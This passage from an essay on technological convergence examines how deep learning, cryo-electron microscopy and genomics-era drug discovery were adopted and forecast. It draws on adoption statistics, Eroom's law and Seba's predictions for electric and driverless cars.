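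Hooker's argument better explains why the shift didn't happen in the 1990s than why it happened in 2012. Rival methods could use GPUs too, although neural networks gained more from them. In 2011 the University of Amsterdam trained a support vector machine on a GPU and won the part of the competition that tests whether a program can locate objects. CUDA had also been out for more than two years when ImageNet appeared, and Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton call the labelled photographs "the essential missing ingredient". Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

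Existing hardware can speed up a technological shift once it has begun. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes how hardware can concentrate researchers' effort on the approaches it makes practical, as GPUs did for deep learning after AlexNet.

### Who saw it coming

The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020), a report on how American computing research reaches the economy, has a chapter on confluence, by which it means computing research becoming part of another industry, such as retail or farming, and eventually transforming it. The report doesn't use neural networks as its example of confluence. It classes them as a "resurgence", in which a promising line of research stalls and then surges, sometimes a decade or more later, when new ideas or missing prerequisites arrive.

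The committee attributes the surge to more computing power and to the data that came from connecting millions of people. These were not independent, since Li needed the internet both to find her photographs and to hire people to label them. A simple model that treats the arrival of each piece as a separate random wait therefore probably overstates how long they should have taken to arrive together. The National Academies nevertheless conclude that it is hard to predict which research will yield benefits quickly.

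LeCun came closest to predicting the change of method. In slides for a 2008 *Panel on Shape Representation*, he reminded vision specialists that handwriting recognition researchers had spent decades looking for features before they began to learn them from data, between about 1985 and 1995. He implied that vision would go the same way. LeCun (2009) added that nobody could build the later layers of features by hand. Neither source predicted when the change would come.

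After his group had good results in speech recognition with GPUs in 2009, Hinton told about a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards. But downloads of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, peaked that year and then fell for three years. Li had expected progress to come from data and was hardly thinking about neural networks. She was incredulous when one won her competition, because she and most of her colleagues had regarded them as obsolete.

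Most specialists did not expect this change. According to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, they believed that people had to design a vision system carefully by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. Around this time, a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design such a system.

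This was a poor reason to reject a paper, but the specialists' doubts about performance had some basis. Neural networks had disappointed on large natural images for twenty years, and their best results were on easier material such as handwritten digits. The winners in the first two years of the competition also improved only slightly on earlier work, so a huge collection of photographs seemed to make little difference.

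Even an optimist would have struggled to date the shift in advance. In 2009 a forecaster could have projected the speed of GPUs and counted the photographs in ImageNet, but nobody knew how much computing power or how many photographs a network would need. In 2010, two years before the competition, LeCun titled a slide "Deep Supervised Learning is Hard" (LeCun, 2010). He made an exception for highly structured networks such as convolutional ones, which worked well for reasons he said theorists did not yet understand.

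## Cryo-electron microscopy after 2013

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, began to adopt cryo-electron microscopy as their main method at about the same time as computer vision laboratories took up deep learning. A computer vision laboratory could make the change with two gaming cards and free code, but cryo-electron microscopy required a microscope that cost £5 million. More than ten years later, structural biologists are still partway through the shift.

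The older method is X-ray crystallography. Researchers grow a crystal from many copies of a protein, fire X-rays at it, and calculate the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. By 2015 this method had supplied about 90% of the structures in the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, according to Callaway's *The revolution will not be crystallized* (2015). But growing a usable crystal can take years, and researchers have struggled to crystallize many proteins, especially those embedded in cell membranes.

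Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) can determine a protein's structure without crystallising it. A researcher puts a drop of protein solution on a small grid, blots it to a thin film, and plunges it into liquid ethane, which freezes the water so quickly that it forms a glass instead of ice crystals. An electron microscope photographs the film, in which the molecules lie at many different angles. Software picks out the individual molecules, estimates each one's orientation, and combines the pictures into a three-dimensional structure.

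Cryo-electron microscopy needs thousands of pictures because the molecule barely stands out from the noise in each one. Electrons break up the molecules they pass through, so the exposure has to be very weak. Averaging N pictures improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √N. If the signal in one picture is a tenth as strong as the noise, it will be ten times as strong in an average of 10,000.

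### Why the structures were blobs

Biologists measure resolution in ångströms (Å), or tenths of a nanometre, and a smaller number means finer detail. According to *Cryo-EM* (Subramaniam, Kühlbrandt and Henderson, 2026), the spiral sections of a protein chain become visible at about 7 Å, most of the side chains that distinguish one amino acid from another at about 3 Å, and water molecules at about 2 Å. Before 2013 cryo-EM generally did no better than 10 Å, and crystallographers called it "blobology". In *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, the structural biologist Helen Saibil remembers a crystallographer asking, pityingly, whether the image on the screen had gone out of focus.

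The main obstacle was blur. Henderson (2017), in *From electron crystallography to single particle cryoEM*, the lecture he gave on sharing that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, describes a rule that he and Peter Rosenthal worked out in 2003. To a first approximation, the number of pictures needed to reach a resolution of d ångströms is

N ∝ e^(B/2d²)

where B measures how badly the fine detail fades. In the late 1990s and early 2000s B was typically 500 to 1,000, and by 2017 the best work had brought it down to 90 or 100. The table shows how much a fall from 500 to 100 reduces the number of pictures.

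| Resolution wanted | Reduction in the number of pictures |
|---|---|
| 10 Å | 7 times |
| 7 Å | 60 times |
| 4 Å | 270,000 times |
| 3 Å | 4.5 billion times |

Sharper images turn an impossible project into a few days on the microscope for someone who wants to see atoms, but they hardly matter to someone who needs only a molecule's rough shape. A steady improvement in one component can therefore cause a sudden change in what the whole method can do, even if no other component improves.

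### The pieces and their dates

| Piece | When it became available |
|---|---|
| Freezing molecules in a thin film of glassy ice | Early 1980s |
| Averaging single molecules into a three-dimensional structure | 1987, and 1991 for frozen ones |
| Brighter electron sources, steadier stages and better vacuums | 1990s |
| Direct electron detectors | Better than film in tests by 2009, on sale from about 2012 |
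| Correction for movement during the exposure | 2012 and 2013 |
| RELION, a program for statistical image processing | 2012 |

Until 2012 the best way to record electrons was photographic film, which microscopists had to dry for weeks before use, then develop and scan. Digital cameras of the time were more convenient but had to turn the electrons into light first, which lost detail. In 2002 Renato Turchetta, a physicist at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory near Oxford, brought Henderson's colleagues in Cambridge a chip that detected electrons directly. It gave an excellent signal, but the beam quickly ruined it. Making the chip tough and sensitive enough took about seven years, and companies then turned it and two similar designs into products.

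The detectors also read out fast enough to record a film instead of a single photograph. The electron beam makes the frozen specimen shift during the exposure, and software could now align the frames to remove much of the resulting blur. RELION, a program Sjors Scheres wrote in Cambridge, uses statistics to work out which way each molecule faces and to sort the molecules by shape, even when the images are very noisy.

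Henderson's group had been struggling with one enzyme, β-galactosidase, since 1997, and its history roughly shows how much each technology improved resolution. The group reached 11 Å with film, 6 Å with a direct detector, and 3.8 Å after adding RELION. In 2015 another team reached 2.2 Å with the new cameras and a higher magnification. The comparison with film isn't entirely fair, because the film images used an 80 keV beam and the detectors work best at 300 keV or more.

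Specimen freezing was evidently already good enough by 2001. In 2015 one of Henderson's colleagues used a microscope with a direct detector to image a specimen that Rosenthal had frozen in 2001, and got an extremely clear picture. Film could also give high resolution for some specimens. In 2013 a team led by Hong Zhou used thousands of film images to reach 3.5 Å on the core of the hepatitis B virus, which is highly symmetrical, so each image contains many copies of the same part. Direct detectors made such results practical for ordinary, asymmetrical molecules.

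Cheap computing mattered mostly after the images had improved. *Advances in methods for atomic resolution macromolecular structure determination* describes how better images led to a burst of new software, some of which used graphics processors and cloud computing to handle far more data.

Structural biologists disagree about whether to call this a confluence. *Electron microscopy holdings of the Protein Data Bank* attributes the change to a "convergence" of freezing methods, optics, detectors, graphics processors and software. *Community recommendations on cryoEM data archiving and validation* treats the detectors as the catalyst, with software, manufacturers and new researchers building on them later. The dates fit the second account better. Freezing had been ready for almost thirty years and good microscopes for about ten, but correcting for movement as effectively required a detector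 that recorded films. Only the RELION software arrived independently at the same time. The case seems to fit the version of the convergence argument in which a field waits for one missing technology, except that the people who needed it knew what it was and spent years building it.

### A forecast without a date

Henderson had said in the 1990s that all this was possible. At a meeting in Grenoble, he told about fifty X-ray microscopy specialists that electrons did far less damage than X-rays for the same information. They were angry because they wanted several million euros for an X-ray microscope, and he decided to write a review setting out the physics.

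*The potential and limitations of neutrons, electrons and X-rays for atomic resolution* (1995) concludes that electrons give the most information for a given amount of damage to the sample. If a molecule has a mass of about 100 kilodaltons (kDa) or more, somewhat bigger than haemoglobin, each picture should contain enough information to work out its orientation. About 10,000 pictures would then be enough for a structure at atomic resolution, without a crystal. Henderson added that real images fell short of the theoretical ones, so in practice people would need more pictures and larger molecules.

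The review gave no date, though it did remark that electron microscopy had the greatest potential for "immediate progress". Henderson was privately more optimistic. In an interview with Mejd Alsari, he recalled that the group told a visiting scientist they would solve ten structures at atomic resolution in a year, and that the problems they then discovered took "another 15 years or something like that". Calculating what physics allows does not help predict how long engineers will take to build a detector that survives the beam.

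The calculation has held up fairly well. Scientists have since solved structures as small as 32 and 40 kDa, though proteins under 50 kDa still account for less than 2% of cryo-EM maps. Researchers still typically need far more than 10,000 pictures, and average hundreds of thousands or even millions of molecules. The theory also gave researchers a reason to pursue better images when many of their colleagues thought the method had reached its limit. At a 1997 conference, a speaker called cryo-EM a "niche" method that was unlikely ever to replace crystallography. Henderson replied that it should aim for "global domination", though perhaps not entirely seriously.

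He did make a dated forecast much later. MRC LMB's *Is cryo-EM taking over structural biology?* reports that in early 2020 he estimated that cryo-EM would determine more protein structures than crystallography by 2024.

### Counting the structures

In 2014 the German structural biologist Werner Kühlbrandt called the improvement a "resolution revolution", and the name stuck. The average resolution of cryo-EM structures in the archive improved from worse than 14 Å in 2013 to better than about 4 Å by 2022, as *Protein Data Bank* reports. This is a change in the performance curve. Adoption moved more slowly, and the best available measure of it is the archive's own count of the structures it releases each year, in RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*. (RCSB PDB is the American partner in the archive. The share is of all structures released, including those from a few minor methods.)

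| Year | Cryo-EM | X-ray | Cryo-EM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 67 | 8,141 | 0.8% |
| 2014 | 192 | 8,798 | 2.0% |
| 2016 | 412 | 9,921 | 3.8% |
| 2018 | 882 | 9,853 | 7.9% |
| 2020 | 2,386 | 11,194 | 17% |
| 2022 | 4,104 | 9,818 | 29% |
| 2024 | 5,789 | 9,196 | 37% |
| 2025 | 7,240 | 10,084 | 41% |

The number of cryo-EM structures grew by about 10% a year from 2002 to 2012 and by 54% a year for the next six years, so the takeoff clearly began around 2012. Kühlbrandt called the change a revolution when cryo-EM accounted for 2% of the year's structures, and its share took another four or five years to reach 10%.

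Deposition figures are more current than release figures, because most researchers ask the archive to hold a structure until they publish. According to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*, cryo-EM supplied 45.3% of the 20,974 structures deposited in 2025, and crystallography 53.1%. Over the first nine months the figures were 43.0% and 55.4%, which implies that cryo-EM led in the last quarter by roughly 53% to 46%. In the first quarter of 2026, cryo-EM led by 54.5% to 44.5%.

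Henderson's forecast was therefore one or two years early, which is good for a forecast made about five years ahead. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to the shares for 2016 and 2019, gives about the same date as the forecast, passing 50% in mid-2023. It puts the 2025 share of releases at 66%, which is above the actual share because growth has slowed more than the curve predicts.

We can't yet give the time from 10% to 90% adoption because growth has slowed. Cryo-EM may be approaching a ceiling well short of the whole field, or growth may just have been held back for a few years. The table shows three possible ceilings, assuming that the log-odds of adoption keep rising at their average rate since 2019.

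| Ceiling | 10% of ceiling | 90% of ceiling | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of structures | 2017 | 2026 | About 10 years |
| 70% | Late 2017 | 2031 | About 13 years |
| 100% | 2018 | 2035 | About 16 years |

The figure in the first row already looks too low, given the depositions in early 2026. With the other two figures, the shift would take about half as long as factory electrification and three or four times as long as the adoption of hybrid corn in Iowa. Biologists had been averaging pictures of single molecules since 1975, so the rise would take less than half as long as the component technologies took to mature, which is quick but not very sudden.

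Specialists who already used electron microscopes moved much faster. No map in the Electron Microscopy Data Bank, a sister archive, came from a direct detector before 2011, but 70% of those released in 2016 did, according to figures quoted in *New developments in crystallography*. If the share had reached 10% in 2013, this would imply about four years from 10% to 90%. These specialists needed a new camera, whereas a crystallographer needed a new microscope and new skills. As with the Illinois corn districts, change looks more sudden in a smaller, more uniform group.

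The number of structures is also an imperfect measure of how many people use each method. A single cryo-EM dataset often yields several entries, one for each shape the molecule takes, and crystallographers often deposit the same protein many times with different small molecules attached.

### Sharing the microscopes

In 2015 Scheres estimated that his laboratory spent £3,000 a day on running its cryo-EM facility and another £1,000 on electricity, mostly for computers. Like the mechanical reaper, a microscope costs much the same to buy however little its owner uses it. If one costs £5 million, lasts ten years and takes £4,000 a day to run, a group that needs it for ten days a year would pay about £54,000 for its share, compared with nearly £2 million a year to own and run one alone.

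Funders therefore set up national centres. In Britain, Saibil and the Oxford biologist Dave Stuart persuaded the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, to pay for microscopes at the national synchrotron, a large machine that produces X-rays for visiting scientists. They asked for one, but the Trust gave them two so that the centre could keep running if one broke. The centre opened in 2015 and had seven or eight microscopes by about 2020. It adopted the synchrotron's system for allocating machine time, so crystallographers could apply to use the new method through a process they already knew.

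When laboratories share microscopes, fewer are needed and adoption can be faster. In the earlier example of 400 laboratories and a single manufacturer, adoption took 16 years to go from 10% to 90%. If ten laboratories share each microscope, it takes less than two years. Sharing also reduces the training that each group needs, because specialists run the microscope. Henderson told Alsari that many users just want to say "here is my protein, I want the structure".

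Other countries did the same. Leiden's centre, which features in Leiden University's *Making the invisible visible* (2026), dates from around 2011. Henderson told Alsari in an interview that Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which has its own synchrotron, was thinking of adding a cryo-EM centre. The laboratory's *Built for Discovery* (2026) marks five years of a centre there. It's hard to say how much these centres sped up adoption, since the countries that built them were also the most interested in the method. But a technique this expensive could hardly have spread to ordinary laboratories without them.

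Other factors still limit the technique. Most people still freeze their samples much as Jacques Dubochet's group did in the 1980s, and freezing puts the film under stress, which the electron beam releases as movement. Henderson thought in 2017 that this movement was the main reason why images still fell short of what theory predicted. He estimated that removing it could cut the number of images needed for a 3 Å structure about thirtyfold, which would let existing microscopes do much more. Results also depend on how stable and uniform the protein is, which better detectors cannot change. In the early years, trust was also a problem. Critics said that the images behind a 2013 structure of an HIV protein were white noise, and in 2015 researchers urged journals to give referees more detail on how authors had made their structures.

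### What crystals are still for

Since 2016, crystallography has still produced about 10,000 structures a year, but cryo-EM accounts for nearly all of the increase in yearly releases. The biochemist Venki Ramakrishnan, who shared a Nobel Prize for crystal structures of the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, predicted in 2015 that cryo-EM would largely replace crystallography "for large molecules". This forecast was narrower and more accurate than a prediction that cryo-EM would dominate the whole field. For native complexes of membrane proteins, cryo-EM has supplied more than ten times as many structures as crystallography.

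Crystallography keeps an advantage for small proteins and for solving many structures of the same target. A drug company, for example, may want to see hundreds of candidate molecules bound to one protein. Henderson said in the Alsari interview that once the company has a crystal, a synchrotron can produce 300 structures a day, while a cryo-EM microscope at the time managed about one. Better detectors and software have since narrowed the gap, but crystals suit this work so well that a ceiling of 100% for cryo-EM seems unlikely.

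The newest uncertainty is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. According to Subramaniam and colleagues, biologists can now start with a predicted structure, use experiments to test and correct it, and use AlphaFold's models to recognise molecules in crowded, low-contrast images of whole cells. Subramaniam and colleagues doubt that prediction will replace experiments in the near future, because a plausible model still needs checking and future prediction programs will need far more experimental structures to train on. They have an interest in that conclusion, but the counts so far support it. Since AlphaFold arrived in 2021, the yearly number of cryo-EM structures has more than doubled and the number from crystallography has risen slightly.

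## Drug discovery after genomics and automated screening

Drug companies use the shapes of proteins to work out which molecules might act on them. In the 1990s many people expected this technique, together with automated chemistry, automated testing and the human genome, to transform the search for new medicines. The tools improved greatly and companies adopted them, but the number of new drugs per dollar of research kept falling until about 2010.

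A typical project of the period began with a target, a protein that seemed to contribute to a disease. Researchers looked for a molecule that would block or stimulate it, then tested the molecule in cells and animals. The best candidates went into clinical trials. Phase 1 mainly checks safety, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Most candidates fail, and revenue from the few that reach the market has to cover the cost of the failures.

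### The pieces and the promises

| Piece | What it does | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial chemistry | Makes many related molecules at once | Perhaps 800 times more molecules per chemist per year, over the 1980s and 1990s |
| High-throughput screening | Uses robots to test large collections of molecules against a target | Ten times cheaper than in the mid-1990s |
| DNA sequencing | Finds genes, and so possible targets | Over a billion times faster than in the 1970s |
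| Computer-aided and structure-based design | Uses a target's shape to choose or refine molecules | At least 1,000 times less labour per crystal structure than 50 years earlier |

These figures come from a 2012 review by the drug industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues. Scannell and Bosley (2016) quote the review at length in *When Quality Beats Quantity*.

The human genome sequence came last. President Bill Clinton announced a first draft at a ceremony on 26 June 2000 (White House, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England*, 2000). Francis Collins, who led the public project, said it could now read 1,000 letters of DNA a second. At that rate, reading all three billion letters once takes about five weeks.

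Clinton said that genome science would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Craig Venter, whose company Celera had sequenced the genome in competition with the public project, saw at least the potential to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes". Neither man gave a year. Clinton's one checkable example was new drugs, then in trials, that attacked the faulty genes in some leukaemias and breast cancers. Regulators approved one such leukaemia drug, imatinib, the following year.

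The geneticist C. Thomas Caskey made the convergence argument explicitly in "The Convergence of Disruptive Technologies Enabling a New Industrial Approach to Health Products", a chapter in a Dallas Fed volume on the economics of biotechnology.

The consultancy BCG's June press release, *Boston Consulting Group Quantifies Benefits of Genomic Technologies for Streamlined Drug Discovery* (2001), put the cost of developing a drug at $880 million and said that genomics could cut up to $300 million and two years from it. The Pharma Letter's *Importance of genomics in pharma R&D assessed by two consultants* (2001) noted that $880 million was well above the figures the industry usually cited. BCG's July announcement, *Potential for Huge Rewards but High Risks Identified in report on Genetics* (2001), added that genetics, meaning the study of how inherited differences affect disease and the response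 to drugs, could save more than $500 million per drug in the best case, but warned of many hurdles.

BCG attributed 75% of the cost of a drug to failures, and Peter Tollman, a BCG vice president, told Pihl-Carey of the trade publication BioWorld that most of the savings from genetics would come from a better success rate in the clinic. Raising the success rate can save more than making discovery cheaper. If a company spends $90 million on each candidate, including $20 million on discovery, and one candidate in ten succeeds, each new drug costs $900 million. Halving the cost of discovery would reduce that to $800 million, while doubling the success rate would reduce it to $450 million. The forecast therefore depended on the new tools making candidates more likely to work in patients, and none of the improvements in the table is a measure of that.

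Ten years later, BCG's *Can R&D Be Fixed?* reported that screening and genomics had greatly improved individual steps of research while the output of new drugs had consistently declined.

### Eroom's law

According to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, the 2012 review by Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. Over 60 years, that is about a 100-fold decline (2^(60/9)). The review called the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

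On this trend, a drug that cost $880 million in 2001 would have cost about $1.8 billion by 2010 in the same dollars. If BCG's June forecast had fully come true, the cost would have fallen to $580 million. The trend began four decades before combinatorial chemistry, so the new tools can't have caused it, but they didn't interrupt it.

Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes:

- New drugs have to improve on an ever larger stock of good old ones, many of them now cheap. The review calls this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because a new song would be hard to sell if people had to prefer it to every Beatles record and could have the records for nothing.
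- Regulators become more cautious after each safety scandal and rarely relax afterwards.
- Companies tend to respond to competition by adding staff and projects.
- Companies overestimate how much basic research and large-scale screening raise the chance that a drug will work in people.

Only the last of these concerns the tools. If the Beatles problem or regulation accounts for most of the decline, the tools may have helped a great deal but been outweighed. The review doesn't establish how much each cause contributed.

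The size of the decline also depends on the sample. A reply in the trade magazine GEN (2007) used figures from the Harvard management scholar Gary Pisano to argue that productivity had risen. Among the 20 largest drug companies, spending per new drug launched fell from $4.3 billion in 1985 to $1.3 billion in 2004, and among publicly held biotechnology companies it fell from $2.0 billion to $1.2 billion. But launches vary widely from year to year and result from spending many years earlier, so comparing two single years is a weak test. The 60-year series is less sensitive to the choice of years.

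### Was there a biotechnology revolution?

Two British researchers, Nightingale and Martin, had already questioned the forecasts in 2004. In *The myth of the biotech revolution*, they compared research spending with several measures of output and found that output had not kept pace. According to BioEdge's summary, *Is the biotech revolution a myth?*, worldwide spending had risen tenfold while the number of new drugs stayed about the same, and companies had developed only a handful of successful biological drugs since genetic engineering became available. Nightingale and Martin concluded that biotechnology was spreading slowly and incrementally, as most technologies do.

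In 2007 they returned to the question with Michael Hopkins and two other colleagues in a longer article that also covered changes in clinical practice and in how companies organise research. It again described gradual change rather than a revolution.

The number of new drugs does not measure how good they are. *Disappointing biotech*, in the British medical journal BMJ, examined the 61 biotechnology medicines other than diagnostics that European regulators approved between 1995 and 2003. Only 15, about a quarter, were therapeutic innovations, meaning that they treated a disease that had no effective treatment, worked better than existing drugs, or helped patients whom those drugs had failed. We would need the same figure for conventional drugs to know whether biotechnology did worse.

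Niosi and McKelvey (2018), in *Relating business model innovations and innovation cascades*, instead describe biotechnology since the 1980s as a cascade, a long series of radical innovations in which each makes the next possible. They point to growth in patents from 74 in 11 countries in 1980 to almost 11,000 in 49 countries in 2013. A field can produce patents and new firms at this rate without producing more medicines, so both accounts may be right on their own measures. Niosi and McKelvey also argue that cascades make the future less predictable, which would make a confluence harder to date.

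Nightingale and Martin thought the forecasts were too optimistic, partly because innovators need to create high expectations to raise money. *Personalised Medicine and the Economy of Biotechnological Promise* traces this pressure to the 1970s, when governments began to ask for evidence that science produced public benefits, which many people took to mean new products. People who use a forecast to raise money have to promise a large benefit, preferably soon. BCG's forecasts were more careful than most, but BCG sold advice on how to achieve the savings it predicted.

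### Why testing more compounds may not help

Scannell and Bosley give the most precise account of what the new tools left out. They focus on predictive validity, which is how closely a test's ranking of candidates matches their ranking on the outcome that matters, usually success in patients. They measure it as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the test is uninformative and 1 if it ranks the candidates perfectly.

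Drug discovery is a series of filters. If A of the starting candidates would eventually succeed in patients and U would not, the ratio of good to bad ones after several stages is

Q = (A/U) × (T₁/F₁) × (T₂/F₂) × …

where T is the share of good candidates that a stage lets through and F is the share of bad ones. Suppose that there is one good candidate for every 10,000 bad ones, and that each of three stages passes half of the good and 5% of the bad. Each stage improves the ratio tenfold, so it ends at one to ten. If one of the stages passes good and bad candidates at the same rate, the ratio ends at one to a hundred, however cheaply or quickly that stage runs.

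To compare quality with quantity, they assume that candidates' scores on a test and their true quality in patients both follow bell curves. Let y be a candidate's score and r the quality it needs for success, both in standard deviations above the average. Candidates with score y have an average quality of ρy, with a spread of √(1 − ρ²) around it. The chance that one of them is good enough is therefore

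P = Φ((ρy − r) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A company that tests more compounds can be choosier and insist on a higher y. The table gives the chance of success for a compound that only just makes the cut, when 1% of all the compounds would succeed in patients.

| Compounds tested for each one selected | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
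| 1,000 | 2.1% | 12% | 18% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 18% | 29% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 25% | 41% | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1% | 32% | 52% | 74% |

A company that tests 10,000 compounds for each one it selects, with a correlation of 0.4, has an 18% chance of success. Testing ten times as many raises this to 25%, and improving the correlation to 0.5 raises it to 29%. With a correlation of 0.1, even a thousandfold increase in testing makes little difference. If a company tests a hundred times as many compounds but the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.4, its chance of success drops from 28% to 25%.

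Scannell and Bosley found that a gain of 0.1 in the correlation beat a tenfold increase in testing over much of the range they examined. But if only one compound in 100,000 would succeed, a company that starts from a correlation of 0.5 and 10,000 tests per selection gains more from the extra testing, which raises its chance of success from 0.27% to 0.69%. The better correlation raises it to 0.55%.

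Several mediocre tests don't make up for the lack of a good one. In another calculation, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Two tests in a row with correlations of 0.7 find one for every 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 find one for every 70. Both combinations also let through a higher proportion of bad candidates. A second test can make the selection worse if it mostly agrees with the first and has little connection with results in patients.

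Scannell and Bosley suggest that most people in drug discovery would regard a difference of 0.1 in a correlation as too small to notice, or as unknowable. A manager can easily report how many compounds a robot tested last month, but can only make an educated guess at a test's predictive validity. Companies therefore had reasons to keep testing more compounds when they should have been improving the validity of their tests.

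Scannell and Bosley also suggest why predictive validity may have fallen over time. When a laboratory test or an animal model predicts patients' responses well, researchers use it to find good treatments and then have little reason to keep using it. They move on to diseases that still lack treatments, often because the available models are poor. Nightingale and Martin had said that biotechnology companies picked the "low-hanging fruit" first. Scannell and Bosley criticise this kind of explanation as nearly circular, since people tend to judge how low the fruit hung by how easily it was picked. Their own version is more specific, because one can at least try to check how well a disease model predicts.

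The calculations show that a modest decline in the average validity of the industry's models could explain Eroom's law, but not whether one happened, because nobody has measured that validity for 1960 or 2000. Direct measurement would require giving many candidates to patients, including ones that had failed in the laboratory. The indirect evidence is consistent with low validity. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes a review of 57 projects in which more than two thirds ran into major discrepancies with the published findings behind them, which led companies to end the projects. Another company tried to reproduce 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with six. According to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, only about a third of highly cited animal studies translated into randomised trials in people. But these results do not separate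 laboratory findings that fail to repeat from those that repeat in mice but are wrong about humans.

In the convergence argument, the component that improves most slowly limits how far the total cost can fall. In drug discovery, that component seems to have been predictive validity, meaning how well results in a model such as a mouse predict results in patients, and it was missing from the list of converging technologies. A forecaster in 2000 could have projected the cost of sequencing and screening for the next ten years, but no comparable data series existed for predictive validity.

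### A late recovery

Eroom's law seems to have stopped holding around 2010. Scannell and Bosley noticed a rise in drug approvals from about 2012. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Michael Ringel, two colleagues at BCG and Scannell, reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of R&D spending had begun to increase. The US FDA approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 59 in 2018, although 2010 was a poor year and 2018 a record one.

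Scannell and Bosley attribute the improvement to particular cancers and rare diseases with strong, simple genetic causes. For these diseases, a laboratory test built around the faulty gene has high predictive validity, and a genetic test can pick out the patients the drug should help. Imatinib fits this description. Human genetics also seems to help more widely. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* that drug projects whose target had support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval as those without it.

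If this is right, sequencing the genome did eventually raise the success rate in the clinic, as BCG predicted, but at least ten years later than the forecasts of 2000 and 2001 implied. Part of the rise may have other causes, such as regulators accepting smaller trials for rare diseases. Many of the new drugs treat few people, so a count of approvals overstates the gain in public health.

The delay gives some support to the view that critics mistook slow diffusion for failure. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* applies performance S-curves to the science behind cancer drugs and stresses the long lag that often precedes a successful product. *Promises Past and Future* makes a similar point about gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes. More than twenty years after the White House ceremony, doctors can offer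 gene therapies, and several people who took part in the events of 2000 consider this a success. Critics reply that the promised transformation of medicine is still a long way off.

Nightingale and Martin would probably accept most of this, since they predicted slow diffusion. But slow diffusion is a poor defence of the original forecasts, which promised faster and cheaper drugs to companies and governments planning for the next few years. The upturn came a decade late and took most of another decade to produce less than a threefold rise in approvals, so it was not a sudden shift. It also recovered only a small part of the hundredfold fall in efficiency.

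### Drugs designed with AI

Companies now use machine learning to choose targets and design molecules, and their forecasts resemble those of 2001. In 2021 Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano argued that success in clinical trials matters more than the speed or cost of discovery, and that most AI work aimed to make molecules rather than to decide which ones would help patients. Scannell recommends their papers in an essay on Eroom's law for the OECD.

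The early trial results fit that warning. In 2024 a group led by Madura Jayatunga at BCG counted the outcomes for molecules that AI had helped discover. In phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the historical average. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate. The phase 2 figure is very uncertain because it covers only ten molecules, but AI may so far be better at designing safe molecules than at finding ones that help patients.

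Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design the molecule, rentosertib. *Nature Medicine* published a phase 2 trial of the drug with 71 patients in June 2025. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fallen by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is the most direct evidence that AI can find a useful target, but the two groups had fewer than 20 patients each and their uncertainty ranges overlapped.

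In May the company Recursion dropped REC-994, an existing molecule it had picked with the help of machine learning for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Early scans had looked promising, but longer follow-up did not confirm those results.

In December the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists designed with physics simulations and machine learning, had worked better than a placebo in two large phase 3 trials. Its target was already well established, since another company had won approval in 2022 for a psoriasis drug that acts on the same protein. The result shows that computers can help design a good drug where predictive validity is already high, but it is little evidence about diseases for which nobody yet knows the right target.

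## Solar power, electric cars and driverless cars: forecasts for 2030

Tony Seba, whose convergence argument was described earlier, gives a year for most of his forecasts, whereas the people who promised a revolution in medicine around 2000 rarely said when it would arrive. Several of the years Seba named have now passed.

Seba (2014), in *Clean Disruption of Energy and Transportation*, argued that solar power, electric cars and driverless cars would make oil, gas, coal and uranium obsolete for running cars and generating significant amounts of electricity by 2030, and perhaps earlier. He predicted that petrol cars would be unable to compete with electric ones by 2025. He expected the three technologies to reinforce one another. Carmakers' investment would make batteries cheaper, so people could afford to use them to store solar and wind power, and the extra demand would make car batteries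 cheaper still.

Three years later he published a more precise forecast with James Arbib, the other founder of RethinkX. Arbib and Seba (2017), in *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, predicted that "by 2030, within 10 years of regulatory approval", fleets of driverless electric cars would provide 95% of the miles that Americans travel by car. They thought regulators would most likely approve the cars for widespread use in 2021. A ride would then cost 16 cents a mile, compared with 65 cents for someone buying a new petrol car and 34 cents for someone running a car already paid for. They argued that these savings would lead Americans to sell or abandon their cars, and that the number of cars in the country would fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030, of which 26 million would be driverless.

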